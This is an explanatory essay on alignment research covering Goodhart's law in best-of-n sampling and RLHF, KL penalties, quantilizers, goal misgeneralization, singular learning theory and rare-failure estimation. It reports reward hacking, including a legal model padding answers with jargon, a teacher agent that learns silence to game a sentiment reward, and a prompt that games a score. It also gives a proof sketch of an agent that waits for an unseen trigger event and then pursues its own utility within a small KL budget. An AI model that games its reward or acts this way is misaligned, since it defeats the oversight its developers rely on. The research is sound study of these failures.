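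Developers can optimise some imperfect proxies as hard as they like without the proxies failing. The outcome depends mostly on the proxy's largest errors. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is therefore too strong as a general rule.

### A flaw in the top 2%

The simplest way to optimise a proxy is **best-of-n sampling**. A model writes *n* answers to a question, and a program returns the one with the highest score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers:

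| Answer | How often the model writes it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would look sound in a quick check. A single answer has an average quality of 0.74, and the highest-scoring of four averages 0.84. But the chance that at least one of *n* answers is the hack is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 8% for *n* = 4 and 87% for *n* = 100. The highest-scoring of 100 therefore averages only 0.47, much worse than a single answer.

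Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a general formula for this effect. Rank all possible answers by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(*r*) be the average true quality at rank *r*. If there are no ties, the expected quality of the best of *n* is

∫₀¹ Q(*r*) × *n r*ⁿ⁻¹ d*r*.

As *n* grows, the weight *n r*ⁿ⁻¹ moves towards the top ranks. When *n* is 64, nearly half of it lies above the 99th percentile. Gui and colleagues prove that quality can fall as *n* increases only if Q falls somewhere, and that a fault in the top fraction δ of answers has little effect until *n* approaches 1/δ. Most measures of a scoring system average over all ranks, so they may not reveal such a fault. Errors that leave the ranking unchanged do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of adding the same constant to every score.

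### Value plus error

Suppose an answer's score is U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is an error. Let V and X be independent and follow the standard normal distribution. If the score is *u*, then V and X have the same expected value by symmetry, and they add up to *u*, so each has an expected value of *u*/2. An answer that scores 4 therefore has an expected true value of 2. The score is twice the expected true value, but answers with higher scores are still better on average. The highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average true value of about 1.8, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 about 2.7.

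Other kinds of error behave differently. Suppose half of all answers are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). A good answer with score *u* has an error of *u* − 1, and a bad one has an error of *u*, so the odds that the answer is good are

(density of X at *u* − 1) / (density of X at *u*).

The table gives the resulting probability for three kinds of error. The normal errors have standard deviation 1, the exponential errors have density proportional to e⁻ˣ, and the power-law errors have density proportional to 1/*x*⁴ when *x* is large.

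| Score | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With power-law errors, a score of 100 is almost no evidence that the answer is good, because an error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 99. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result for bounded values and errors that don't depend on value. As *n* grows, the expected value of the chosen answer approaches the best possible value if errors are normal, a level between average and best if they are exponential, and the average value if they are heavy-tailed.

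An error is **heavy-tailed** if the chance that it exceeds *x* shrinks more slowly than e^(−*tx*) for every positive *t*. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) give a rough rule for errors that follow a power law, which are heavy-tailed. If the correlation between score and value is ρ, selecting a top-scoring fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.9 is enough to narrow the choice to the top 49%, but narrowing it to the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

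All of this assumes that the size of the error doesn't depend on the true value. If the worst answers have the largest errors, even normal errors can make selection worse than choosing at random, because the highest scores then come from those answers. In one set of such simulations, Gui and colleagues found that selection could fail even when the score ranked up to 83% of pairs correctly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies a case in which low-value options tend to have larger, power-law errors. Selecting for high scores then pushes the true value down to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail of the errors is lighter. The weight of the tail alone therefore doesn't predict the outcome.

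### Measuring optimisation with KL divergence

Researchers often measure how hard a policy has optimised a proxy by the policy's KL divergence from a baseline, such as the model before it was trained on the proxy. They usually report this divergence in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

For best-of-*n* sampling, a baseline answer is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1, and the chosen answer has density *n r*ⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(*n r*ⁿ⁻¹) over chosen answers. Since log *r* averages −1/*n* over them, the result is

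log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For *n* = 100 this is about 3.6 nats, and for *n* = 10,000 about 8.2. Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the best of *n* is almost always the better one when *n* is large, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula is accurate when every answer is rare.

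The same measure appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to maximise

E[U] − β × KL(policy ‖ baseline),

where U is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the best policy, the probability of each answer is its baseline probability multiplied by e^(U/β) and rescaled. The hope is that a policy close to the baseline will stay where the reward model is reliable.

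### When the penalty does not help

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that whether the penalty works depends on the tail of the error. If the error is independent of the true value and both have light tails, the penalty works well. The factor e^(U/β) equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β), where V is the true value and X is the error, so the policy favours high value as well as high error. If value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

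By contrast, if the baseline's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any budget ε > 0, there is a policy with an expected score above M and a KL divergence from the baseline below ε.

Their proof constructs one. Choose a high score *t*, and raise the total probability of all answers that score above *t* to *c*/*t*. This adds roughly *c* or more to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about

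(*c*/*t*) × log(1 / P(U > *t*)),

which goes to zero as *t* grows, because for a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*.

Suppose P(U > *t*) is 1/*t*³, and set *c* = 10 and *t* = 10,000. The policy gives an answer scoring above 10,000 one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the baseline. Its average score rises by at least 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats. With *t* at a million, the same gain requires about 0.0003 nats. If P(U > *t*) were e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would stay close to 10 nats however large *t* was. Because the policy matches the baseline 99.9% of the time, it barely improves the true value, provided the true value has light tails.

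The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Developers can also rule them out by capping the reward, though this can create a new error. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards is penalised no more for an enormous loss than for a large one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare events much more heavily. In the example with *t* = 10,000, one common version of Rényi divergence would be about 14 nats, compared with 0.02 for KL divergence. The paper proves that limiting Rényi divergence prevents unlimited reward inflation for many heavy-tailed rewards, though its theorem doesn't cover power laws.

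Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models. The first model's scores on 30,000 random strings were roughly normally distributed, as were the second's on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The second model's scores on random strings were harder to classify. They then searched for text that would get an extreme score from the second model. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 while adding 13 nats of KL divergence, which is a very poor trade-off. A more powerful search might have found text with a better one.

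In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that as a policy moves away from its baseline, the proxy score keeps rising but the true score rises and then falls. Light tails don't explain this result. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in reward models depend on true value, so that the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in methods that don't train a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

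### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Gui and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, write 256 answers to each maths problem, and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given the question and the answer, accuracy never showed a statistically clear fall as the number of candidate answers, *n*, increased. When one of them was given the answers without the questions, accuracy on the harder set of problems peaked at *n* = 4 and was six percentage points lower at *n* = 256. In public data covering 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all were in code generation.

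These results are encouraging for moderate values of *n*. But the public data had only 32 answers per question, and Gui and colleagues' own theorem implies that so few answers are unlikely to reveal a fault in the top 0.1%.

Training a model on a flawed proxy reward can make it less accurate even as the reward rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes this happening to a legal-reasoning model. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

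The logged KL divergence at step 45 was about 0.007 nats. If that were the total divergence, the probability of any event could have changed by at most about six percentage points. The figure is presumably an average per token (a word or part of a word), so the divergence for a whole answer would be much larger. Developers who watch only the average may think a model has barely changed.

Changing a prompt can also exploit a proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case in which a revised prompt raised a model's score for explanation quality from 23% to 80%. The model had learned to imitate the expected wording and was no more precise at finding defects.

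Several recent methods try to stop optimising before the objective fails. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tunes *n*, the number of answers sampled, to find the point where further selection starts to do harm. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of the tail from the highest-scoring answers to each prompt to decide how hard to optimise. It needs no human labels, but it relies only on the scores. Gui and colleagues' method checks the top answers against known correct ones. This is more direct, but it requires questions that someone can mark.

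### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits optimisation without requiring the designer to know where the proxy fails. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designer chooses a trusted distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, and a fraction *q*. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution.

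Each action in the top fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and every other action gets probability zero. If an action's hidden harm is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of the trusted distribution.

Suppose a person would take a disastrous action one time in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would take one at most one time in 10,000, even if every disastrous action had a very high score. Best-of-100 sampling has the same hundredfold limit, since it can return a disastrous action only if one of its 100 samples is disastrous. But the quantilizer has the highest expected utility of all policies that never make any action more than 100 times as likely. The policy in Kwa and colleagues' proof far exceeds this limit, making the extreme answers a billion times as likely in the example with *t* = 10,000.

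The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If a person would take a disastrous action one time in a hundred, the bound for *q* = 0.01 is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The guarantee also weakens with repetition. An agent that makes 1,000 separate choices, each with a one-in-10,000 risk of disaster, has about a 10% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 0.1% for the person.

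Some tasks need actions that people almost never take. If a person would think of the right plan once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will choose it at most once in ten million. Lowering *q* to a billionth would let the quantilizer choose the plan reliably, but would also allow up to a billion times the expected harm of the person's own behaviour. A quantilizer is therefore best suited to doing familiar tasks somewhat better than people do.

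A trusted distribution is also hard to find. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, designers must be able to sample from it many times without ever getting a bad output, and nobody knows how to write one down. An obvious substitute is a model trained to imitate people.

### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

Suppose a person would never delete the security logs, but a model that imitates the person cannot rule out deletion and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that matches the imitator, deleting the logs one time in a thousand, has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from the person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this difference can be a serious problem even for an ideal imitator.

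The imitator is a Bayesian that uses Solomonoff's prior. For any program that has predicted the person's actions correctly so far, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event E that has never happened before, and then predicts that the actions will maximise a utility function U. The evidence fits both programs equally well, so the imitator can favour the first only because it is shorter.

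The extra code must describe U, E and how close to the maximum the actions should come. Writing K for Kolmogorov complexity, its length is about

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(*c*) + *d* bits,

where *c* is a number that sets the target and *d* is a small constant. The second program has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. An agent can therefore wait for E and then pursue U almost perfectly, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits. If Δ is 30, the agent can do this for about 21 nats over its whole lifetime, even if the person would never act that way.

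More data about the person helps little. It rules out events that have already happened, but there is always a simplest event that hasn't happened yet, and as the data grows, that event's complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the baseline. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, and this was better than risking a negative reply. The agent used much of its budget to start the silence and needed little more to continue it.

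With a budget of 10 nats, the agent managed this only part of the time. A third model comparing transcripts chose the original model's teaching over the budget-10 agent's 85% of the time, and over the budget-20 agent's 89% of the time. The silence was no less frequent in longer conversations, even though they spread the same budget over more tokens, so a limit per token is a poor substitute for a limit on the total.

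The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent found a simple behaviour, silence, that the baseline had not ruled out. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the theory, and the experiment didn't test whether policies that maximise reward are simple in general.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, similar to Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remaining probability goes to asking for help. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the imitator gives zero probability to any action the person would never take, and the agent's KL divergence from the person can't exceed its divergence from the imitator. These guarantees again assume realizability, and nobody yet knows how to build a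 practical version.

### Delegating to an agent with different values

People often delegate to agents whose values differ from their own, such as financial advisers who want higher fees. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses when this is rational, considering the agent's accuracy, values and **reach**, meaning the options and problems available to it.

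Their main theorem is that, under some technical assumptions, a person should let an agent decide every possible problem for her only if she would share its preferences between every two actions after learning exactly what it believes and wants. If they would still disagree about some pair of actions, then some problem offers just those two, and she would do better to decide that one herself.

Delegating a particular kind of problem requires much less. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can choose whether to open a box that contains −$5, $3 or $8 with equal probability. On her own she always opens it, and gains $2 on average. If she delegates the choice to Bob, he can rule out one of the two amounts that are not in the box before he decides. If he shared Alice's values, he would leave the box shut whenever he had ruled out the $8, and Alice would gain $2.33 on average. But opening the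 box is worth either $4 more to Bob than to Alice or $3 less, with equal probability. His choices therefore earn her about $1.92 on average, so she should choose for herself. If his valuation differed from hers by less than $1 in either direction, he would make the same choices as if he shared her values, and she should delegate.

Access to more options can matter more than accuracy or values. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Bob has access to two extra boxes with good contents. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice gains 67 cents on average and Bob gains $1.90, so she should hire him even if he keeps a dollar.

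Access to more options can also make delegation worse. Herrmann and colleagues mention that an AI system might have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation. A proxy's errors may be largest for options that nobody considered when designing it. Alice would also need probabilities for the problems Bob will meet, including kinds she has never seen. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she could learn by delegating repeatedly and comparing the results, but acknowledge that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

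## Which of the solutions that fit the data does training select?

Even a flawless reward may not determine the agent's goal. In the coin game, the designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, but more than one policy earned the full reward, and training selected the wrong one.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this experiment in the video game CoinRun. They also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

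In a maze game, agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner learned to go to that corner, and they still relied on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The training data didn't settle whether colour or shape mattered, so something else about the network or its training determined which one the agent followed.

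The number of parameters doesn't explain which solution training selects. Large networks can fit random labels, and Levine cites a proof that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labels for *n* points in *d* dimensions. Networks of this size could fit their training data and be wrong everywhere else, but in practice they usually do well on new data from the same source.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory shows, roughly, that a Bayesian learner favours solutions with many nearly equivalent parameter settings around them.

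### The penalty for not knowing the parameters

Let *w* stand for a network's *d* parameters, φ(*w*) for their prior, and *p*(*x* | *w*) for the probability that the network gives to an observation *x*. A Bayesian doesn't pick one setting of *w* but averages over all of them. After *n* observations, the **free energy** is

Fₙ = −log ∫ *p*(*x*₁ | *w*) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *w*) × φ(*w*) d*w*.

This is the Bayesian's total surprise at the data, in nats.

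In ordinary statistical models, exactly one setting of *w* gives the true distribution, and the error rises quadratically in every direction away from it. The free energy is then

Fₙ = *n*Sₙ + (*d*/2) log *n* + a bounded term,

where *n*Sₙ is the surprise of someone who knew the true distribution from the start. The second term is the penalty for having to learn *w*. After *n* observations, the plausible settings lie within about 1/√*n* of the true one. This region has a prior probability of about *n*^(−*d*/2), and minus the logarithm of that is (*d*/2) log *n*. Each parameter therefore costs half of log *n*.

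Neural networks violate these conditions because many settings of their parameters compute the same function. Statisticians call such models singular. Let K(*w*) be the KL divergence between the true distribution and the network's, and let *v*(ε) be the prior probability of all settings with K(*w*) ≤ ε. Watanabe showed that as ε shrinks,

*v*(ε) ≈ *c* × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(*m*−1).

The exponent λ is the **learning coefficient**, and the whole number *m* is its multiplicity. The free energy becomes

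Fₙ = *n*Sₙ + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* + a bounded term.

In an ordinary model λ is *d*/2 and *m* is 1, so the formula reduces to the first one. In a singular model λ is at most *d*/2 and often much smaller. The Bayesian's expected error on a new observation from the same source, measured by KL divergence, is about λ/*n*. A network with very many parameters can therefore learn from relatively little data if its λ is small.

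### Two parameters for the price of less than one

Consider a network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and suppose the right output is always zero. Apart from a constant factor, K is *a*²*b*². The network is perfect whenever *a* or *b* is zero, so the perfect settings form two crossing lines. If *a* and *b* both lie between −1 and 1, the area where *a*²*b*² ≤ ε is

4√ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

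So λ is ½ and *m* is 2. For comparison, *a*² + *b*² is zero at only one point, and the area where it is at most ε is πε. When ε is one millionth, the earlier area is about 0.03 and this one is 10,000 times smaller.

With a million observations, log *n* is 13.8 and log log *n* is 2.6, so the penalties are:

| K | λ | *m* | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*² + *b*² | 1 | 1 | 13.8 |
| *a*²*b*² | ½ | 2 | 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3 |

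Ignoring the bounded terms, the model with crossing lines assigns the data a probability about 14,000 times higher than the other model does, even though both have two parameters and can fit the data perfectly.

### How more data can favour the wrong solution

The same formula applies to the neighbourhood of a single solution, which has its own λ. If two solutions fit equally well and have equal multiplicities, but one has a λ lower by ½, the odds in its favour grow as √*n*. Going from 10,000 observations to a million multiplies the odds by ten.

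In the coin game, a thousand levels left the tester's odds unchanged because she was comparing two policies that both fit the data exactly. Here we are comparing two regions of parameter space, and most settings in each region fit slightly imperfectly. More data rule out these imperfect settings, but more slowly in the region with the smaller λ. If "move right" has the smaller λ, more levels with the coin on the right would make a Bayesian learner more likely to end up with that policy.

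The simpler solution can win for a while even when the data count against it. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare a simple but misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one that fits better. Ignoring smaller terms, the log-odds in favour of the misaligned solution are

Δλ × log *n* − Δℓ × *n*,

where Δλ is how much smaller its λ is and Δℓ is its extra loss per observation. If Δλ is 5 and Δℓ is 0.001 nats, the learner favours the misaligned solution until it has seen about 55,000 observations.

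Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think human values, with all their edge cases, may need a complex solution. They add that compressing a finished model to run on a phone trades accuracy for simplicity, and so could make the problem worse. This is a possible mechanism rather than a forecast, since nobody knows λ for an aligned solution or how to recognise one.

### Measuring λ in a trained network

Mathematicians can work out λ exactly for small models, using a technique from algebraic geometry called resolution of singularities. For large ones, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate it near the parameters *w*\* that training has reached. They draw nearby settings at random, with probability density proportional to

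exp(−*n*β Lₙ(*w*) − (γ/2) ‖*w* − *w*\*‖²), where β = 1/log *n*.

Lₙ is the average loss on the training data, and γ controls how strongly the draws stay close to *w*\*. The estimate is

*n*β × (average of Lₙ over the draws − Lₙ(*w*\*)).

A single parameter with loss *w*² shows why this works. If γ is negligible, the draws have a normal distribution with variance 1/(2*n*β), so their average loss is 1/(2*n*β) and the estimate is ½, which is the correct λ. A loss of 100*w*² has the same λ and also gives ½, because the draws stay closer to zero. The estimate is also correct for a loss of *w*⁴, where it is ¼, and for a parameter with no effect, where it is 0.

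A program makes the draws by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of data, moving slightly back towards *w*\*, and adding random noise. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi had derived exact values of λ. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. The researchers also trained an image classifier, ResNet18, and found that larger training steps, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimate of λ and raised accuracy on test images, even though most runs ended with a training loss of zero.

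Nobody knows the true λ of an ordinary network like ResNet18, so Lau and colleagues could only compare one estimate with another. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) tests such estimates indirectly, using Pythia, a family of open language models with many public checkpoints (copies saved during training). Estimates of λ closely tracked how far the models could be compressed.

A further difficulty is that measuring a local λ requires choosing the size of the neighbourhood, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that with standard settings the draws moved each weight of a billion-parameter Pythia model by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions. A pull towards the trained parameters strong enough to prevent this made the estimate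 reflect only the prior. Published estimates for models of this size may therefore describe a much wider region than the one around the trained parameters.

### What happens when λ jumps

During training, the estimated λ sometimes changes abruptly. According to Levine, the usual interpretation is that the network has moved to a different part of parameter space as a new piece of internal structure forms. Researchers call the study of these changes **developmental interpretability**.

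In an early study of a toy network, λ rose in steps as the loss fell in steps. Small language models also learn in stages. They first learn which word tends to follow which, then longer phrases, and later patterns such as nested brackets. Estimates of λ have helped researchers find where one stage ends and the next begins.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues summarise the experiment most relevant to the theory, in which Liam Carroll and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, on a regression task. The networks could solve the task either by a general method or by memorising the training problems. They first approached the general solution, then moved to memorisation, which had a higher estimated λ but fitted the training data better. A Bayesian learner would make the same move as *n* increased. In this experiment the simpler solution was the desirable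 one, and further training moved the networks away from it.

A jump shows that something has changed, but not what the network has learned. Ji and colleagues tried to link such changes to what Pythia-1B learned. They first intervened on the model to identify the components it uses to close brackets correctly. They then measured how sharply the loss curves around each of the model's 144 components at 154 checkpoints. Changes in total curvature had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's importance to the task, but most of this correlation reflected a trend across the whole model. A measure closer to λ was more specific to each component, but it didn't follow the growth of a bracket-closing component that had already formed.

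Their results also raise the question of whether λ adds anything to curvature, an older and simpler measure. When they separated the two, the part of the λ estimate beyond curvature came mostly from the sampler's draws after they had left the region where the model's predictions stay the same.

### Finding structure in Pythia-1.4B

A single number can't describe everything a language model has learned, so Timaeus now also measures **susceptibilities**. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, define these as the rate at which some average over the draws changes when the training data change slightly. Let *f*(*w*) be a quantity tied to one component of the network, and suppose a change in the data adds *h* × ΔL(*w*) to the loss. Then

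rate of change of the average of *f*, at *h* = 0, = −*n*β × Cov(*f*, ΔL),

where Cov is the covariance over the draws. Researchers can therefore use one set of draws to predict the effect of many different changes to the data, without retraining the network.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Inference*, considered the effects of changes to the data, such as adding more computer code or legal text. They split each effect into contributions from individual tokens and used the results to separate groups of components with different functions in a 3-million-parameter transformer.

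*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) groups tokens whose contributions are similar across the network's components. In Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, this produced 510 interpretable clusters. About half matched features from a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder came from a larger Pythia model, which may have affected the match.

In April 2026 Daniel Murfet and colleagues at Timaeus published a study of Pythia-1.4B, which is a hundred times larger than Pythia-14M. According to Levine, related methods found tens of thousands of candidate structures in it, compared with 510 clusters in the smaller model. But a cluster shows only that the network's components respond to certain tokens in similar ways. To show that the network uses this structure to produce a behaviour, researchers would still have to intervene on it, as Ji and colleagues did with the brackets.

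### Why a small λ is not a safety guarantee

Watanabe's theorem concerns Bayesian learners, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through parameter space and may never reach the region that a Bayesian learner would favour. Two findings suggest that gradient descent behaves somewhat like Bayesian learning. Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan and Håvard Rue derived gradient descent and many other training methods as approximations to one Bayesian rule, and Carroll's transformers moved between solutions in the predicted order. But Ziyin and Chuang's deep linear networks learned the same representation, one that most of the best-fitting solutions lack, so the training method can matter as much as the shape of the loss.

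The theorem also applies only to new data from the same source as the training data, so it guarantees nothing about levels where the coin has moved.

A perfect account of which solution training selects wouldn't ensure that training selects the intended one. As Levine notes, the theory allows a shortcut to have a smaller λ than the behaviour the designers wanted. If someone could estimate λ for both solutions before training, designers could use the theory to detect when their data favour a shortcut.

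The free-energy formula assumes that observations are independent samples from a fixed source. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect what it sees next, so the formula doesn't strictly apply even to the coin agent, which was trained this way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list this as a further challenge. They also concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach, which is why some critics would rather put the effort into safeguards at deployment.

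### Problems that would connect the theory to practice

One of Levine's open problems would compare gradient descent with Bayesian learning in deep linear networks, where both are simple enough to analyse. Starting from small weights, these networks learn one pattern at a time. The strength *a* of a pattern whose final strength is *s* follows

τ × d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*),

where τ sets the speed. It stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly to *s*, with stronger patterns rising first, so the loss falls like a staircase. Levine asks whether λ climbs a matching staircase. The first step is to find the right definition, because on each plateau the network is near a saddle point, where some directions lead downhill and the usual λ doesn't exist.

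Another open problem is whether a small λ leads to a mechanism that people can understand. Networks trained to add numbers on a clock face, where 4 + 3 = 2 if the clock has five hours, often learn to use sines and cosines. Levine asks whether, in a region around a perfect solution that works this way, every perfect solution with the smallest λ does too. The first interesting case has five hours and nine hidden neurons, so a computer algebra system might settle it. A counterexample would show that the simplest solution in Watanabe's sense can be one that people can't understand.

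UK AISI asks whether changes in λ during training can predict when a model will gain a capability or become less honest, and whether susceptibilities can show which change to the data would produce a desired behaviour. More people may soon work on such questions. Hoogland has announced a new organisation founded by researchers from UK AISI's Alignment Team and Timaeus. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

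Levine also poses an open problem based on the coin game. The agent moves along a line, and the coin is in a random place in a fraction ε of the training levels. The problem is to find the probability that a two-layer network, trained from random initial weights, ends up moving right instead of going to the coin.

For linear policies, the answer depends on how the designer represents the coin. Suppose the agent computes a weighted sum of two inputs and goes right if the sum is positive. One input is always 1, and the other is *s* if the coin is on the right and −*s* if it is on the left. When the coin is always on the right, every step of gradient descent changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to *s*, so after enough training the weights are close to that ratio wherever they started. If the coin is then on the left, the sum is proportional to

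1 × 1 + *s* × (−*s*) = 1 − *s*².

With *s* = ½ the agent goes right and misses the coin, and with *s* = 2 it goes left and gets it. Both agents fit the same training levels perfectly. For two-layer networks of finite width, nobody has found which solution training selects for any value of ε, even with only two hidden neurons and a coin that never moves.

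## Can the chance of a rare failure be estimated without observing one?

Nobody can yet predict which solution training will select, so developers have to evaluate the trained network. They usually run it on many inputs and count the failures. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe once in a billion conversations. A tester who samples a million conversations has about a 0.1% chance of seeing one. If she sees none, she can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. At a billion conversations a day, that rate would allow up to about 3,000 catastrophes daily.

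When a failure has a small probability *p*, an estimate from N samples has a typical error of √(*p*/N). Always guessing zero gives an error of *p*. So when *p* is below 1/N, guessing zero is more accurate than sampling.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to do better than sampling by using the structure of the model. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds one time in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating each condition separately takes about three million in all. The gain depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

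### Presuming independence

In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether there could be a general theory of such estimates. Someone making a **heuristic argument**, in their sense, assumes that quantities are independent until finding a reason why they are related, and then revises the estimate.

Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, asks what share of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, and 1 has none. The numbers from 1 to 100 are few enough to check by hand.

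With no other information, one can treat each number as a fair coin toss, which gives an estimate of 50% with a typical error of 5 percentage points. But doubling a number adds exactly one prime factor, so exactly one of *m* and 2*m* has an even number of prime factors. Sixty-six of the 100 numbers can be paired this way (3 with 6, 12 with 24, and so on), and 33 of those have an even number. Only the other 34 need to be guessed, so the estimate is still 50%, but the typical error falls to 2.9 points.

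Perfect squares always have an even number of prime factors, and three of the remaining 34 numbers are squares (1, 25 and 81). Including this fact raises the estimate to 33 + 3 + 15.5 = 51.5%. The true share is 49%, so a correct observation made the estimate worse. Proofs differ in this respect, since new facts never overturn a valid one. Someone could therefore push a heuristic estimate up or down by choosing which facts to mention.

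### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC chose sampling as the standard for judging such estimates. Its **matching sampling principle** is the conjecture that an algorithm given a good explanation of a network's structure can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling with the same amount of computation.

Let M be a network with parameters θ that takes a context *c* and a random input *x*. The principle says that each architecture has an estimator G, and that for every θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, with the following properties. For every tolerance ε, the estimator takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network, it is "mechanistic", and its error satisfies

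E_c[(G(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[M(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x M(*c*, *x*)].

The right-hand side is the average squared error of an estimate from 1/ε² random samples. The context is included because, without it, π could simply contain the answer.

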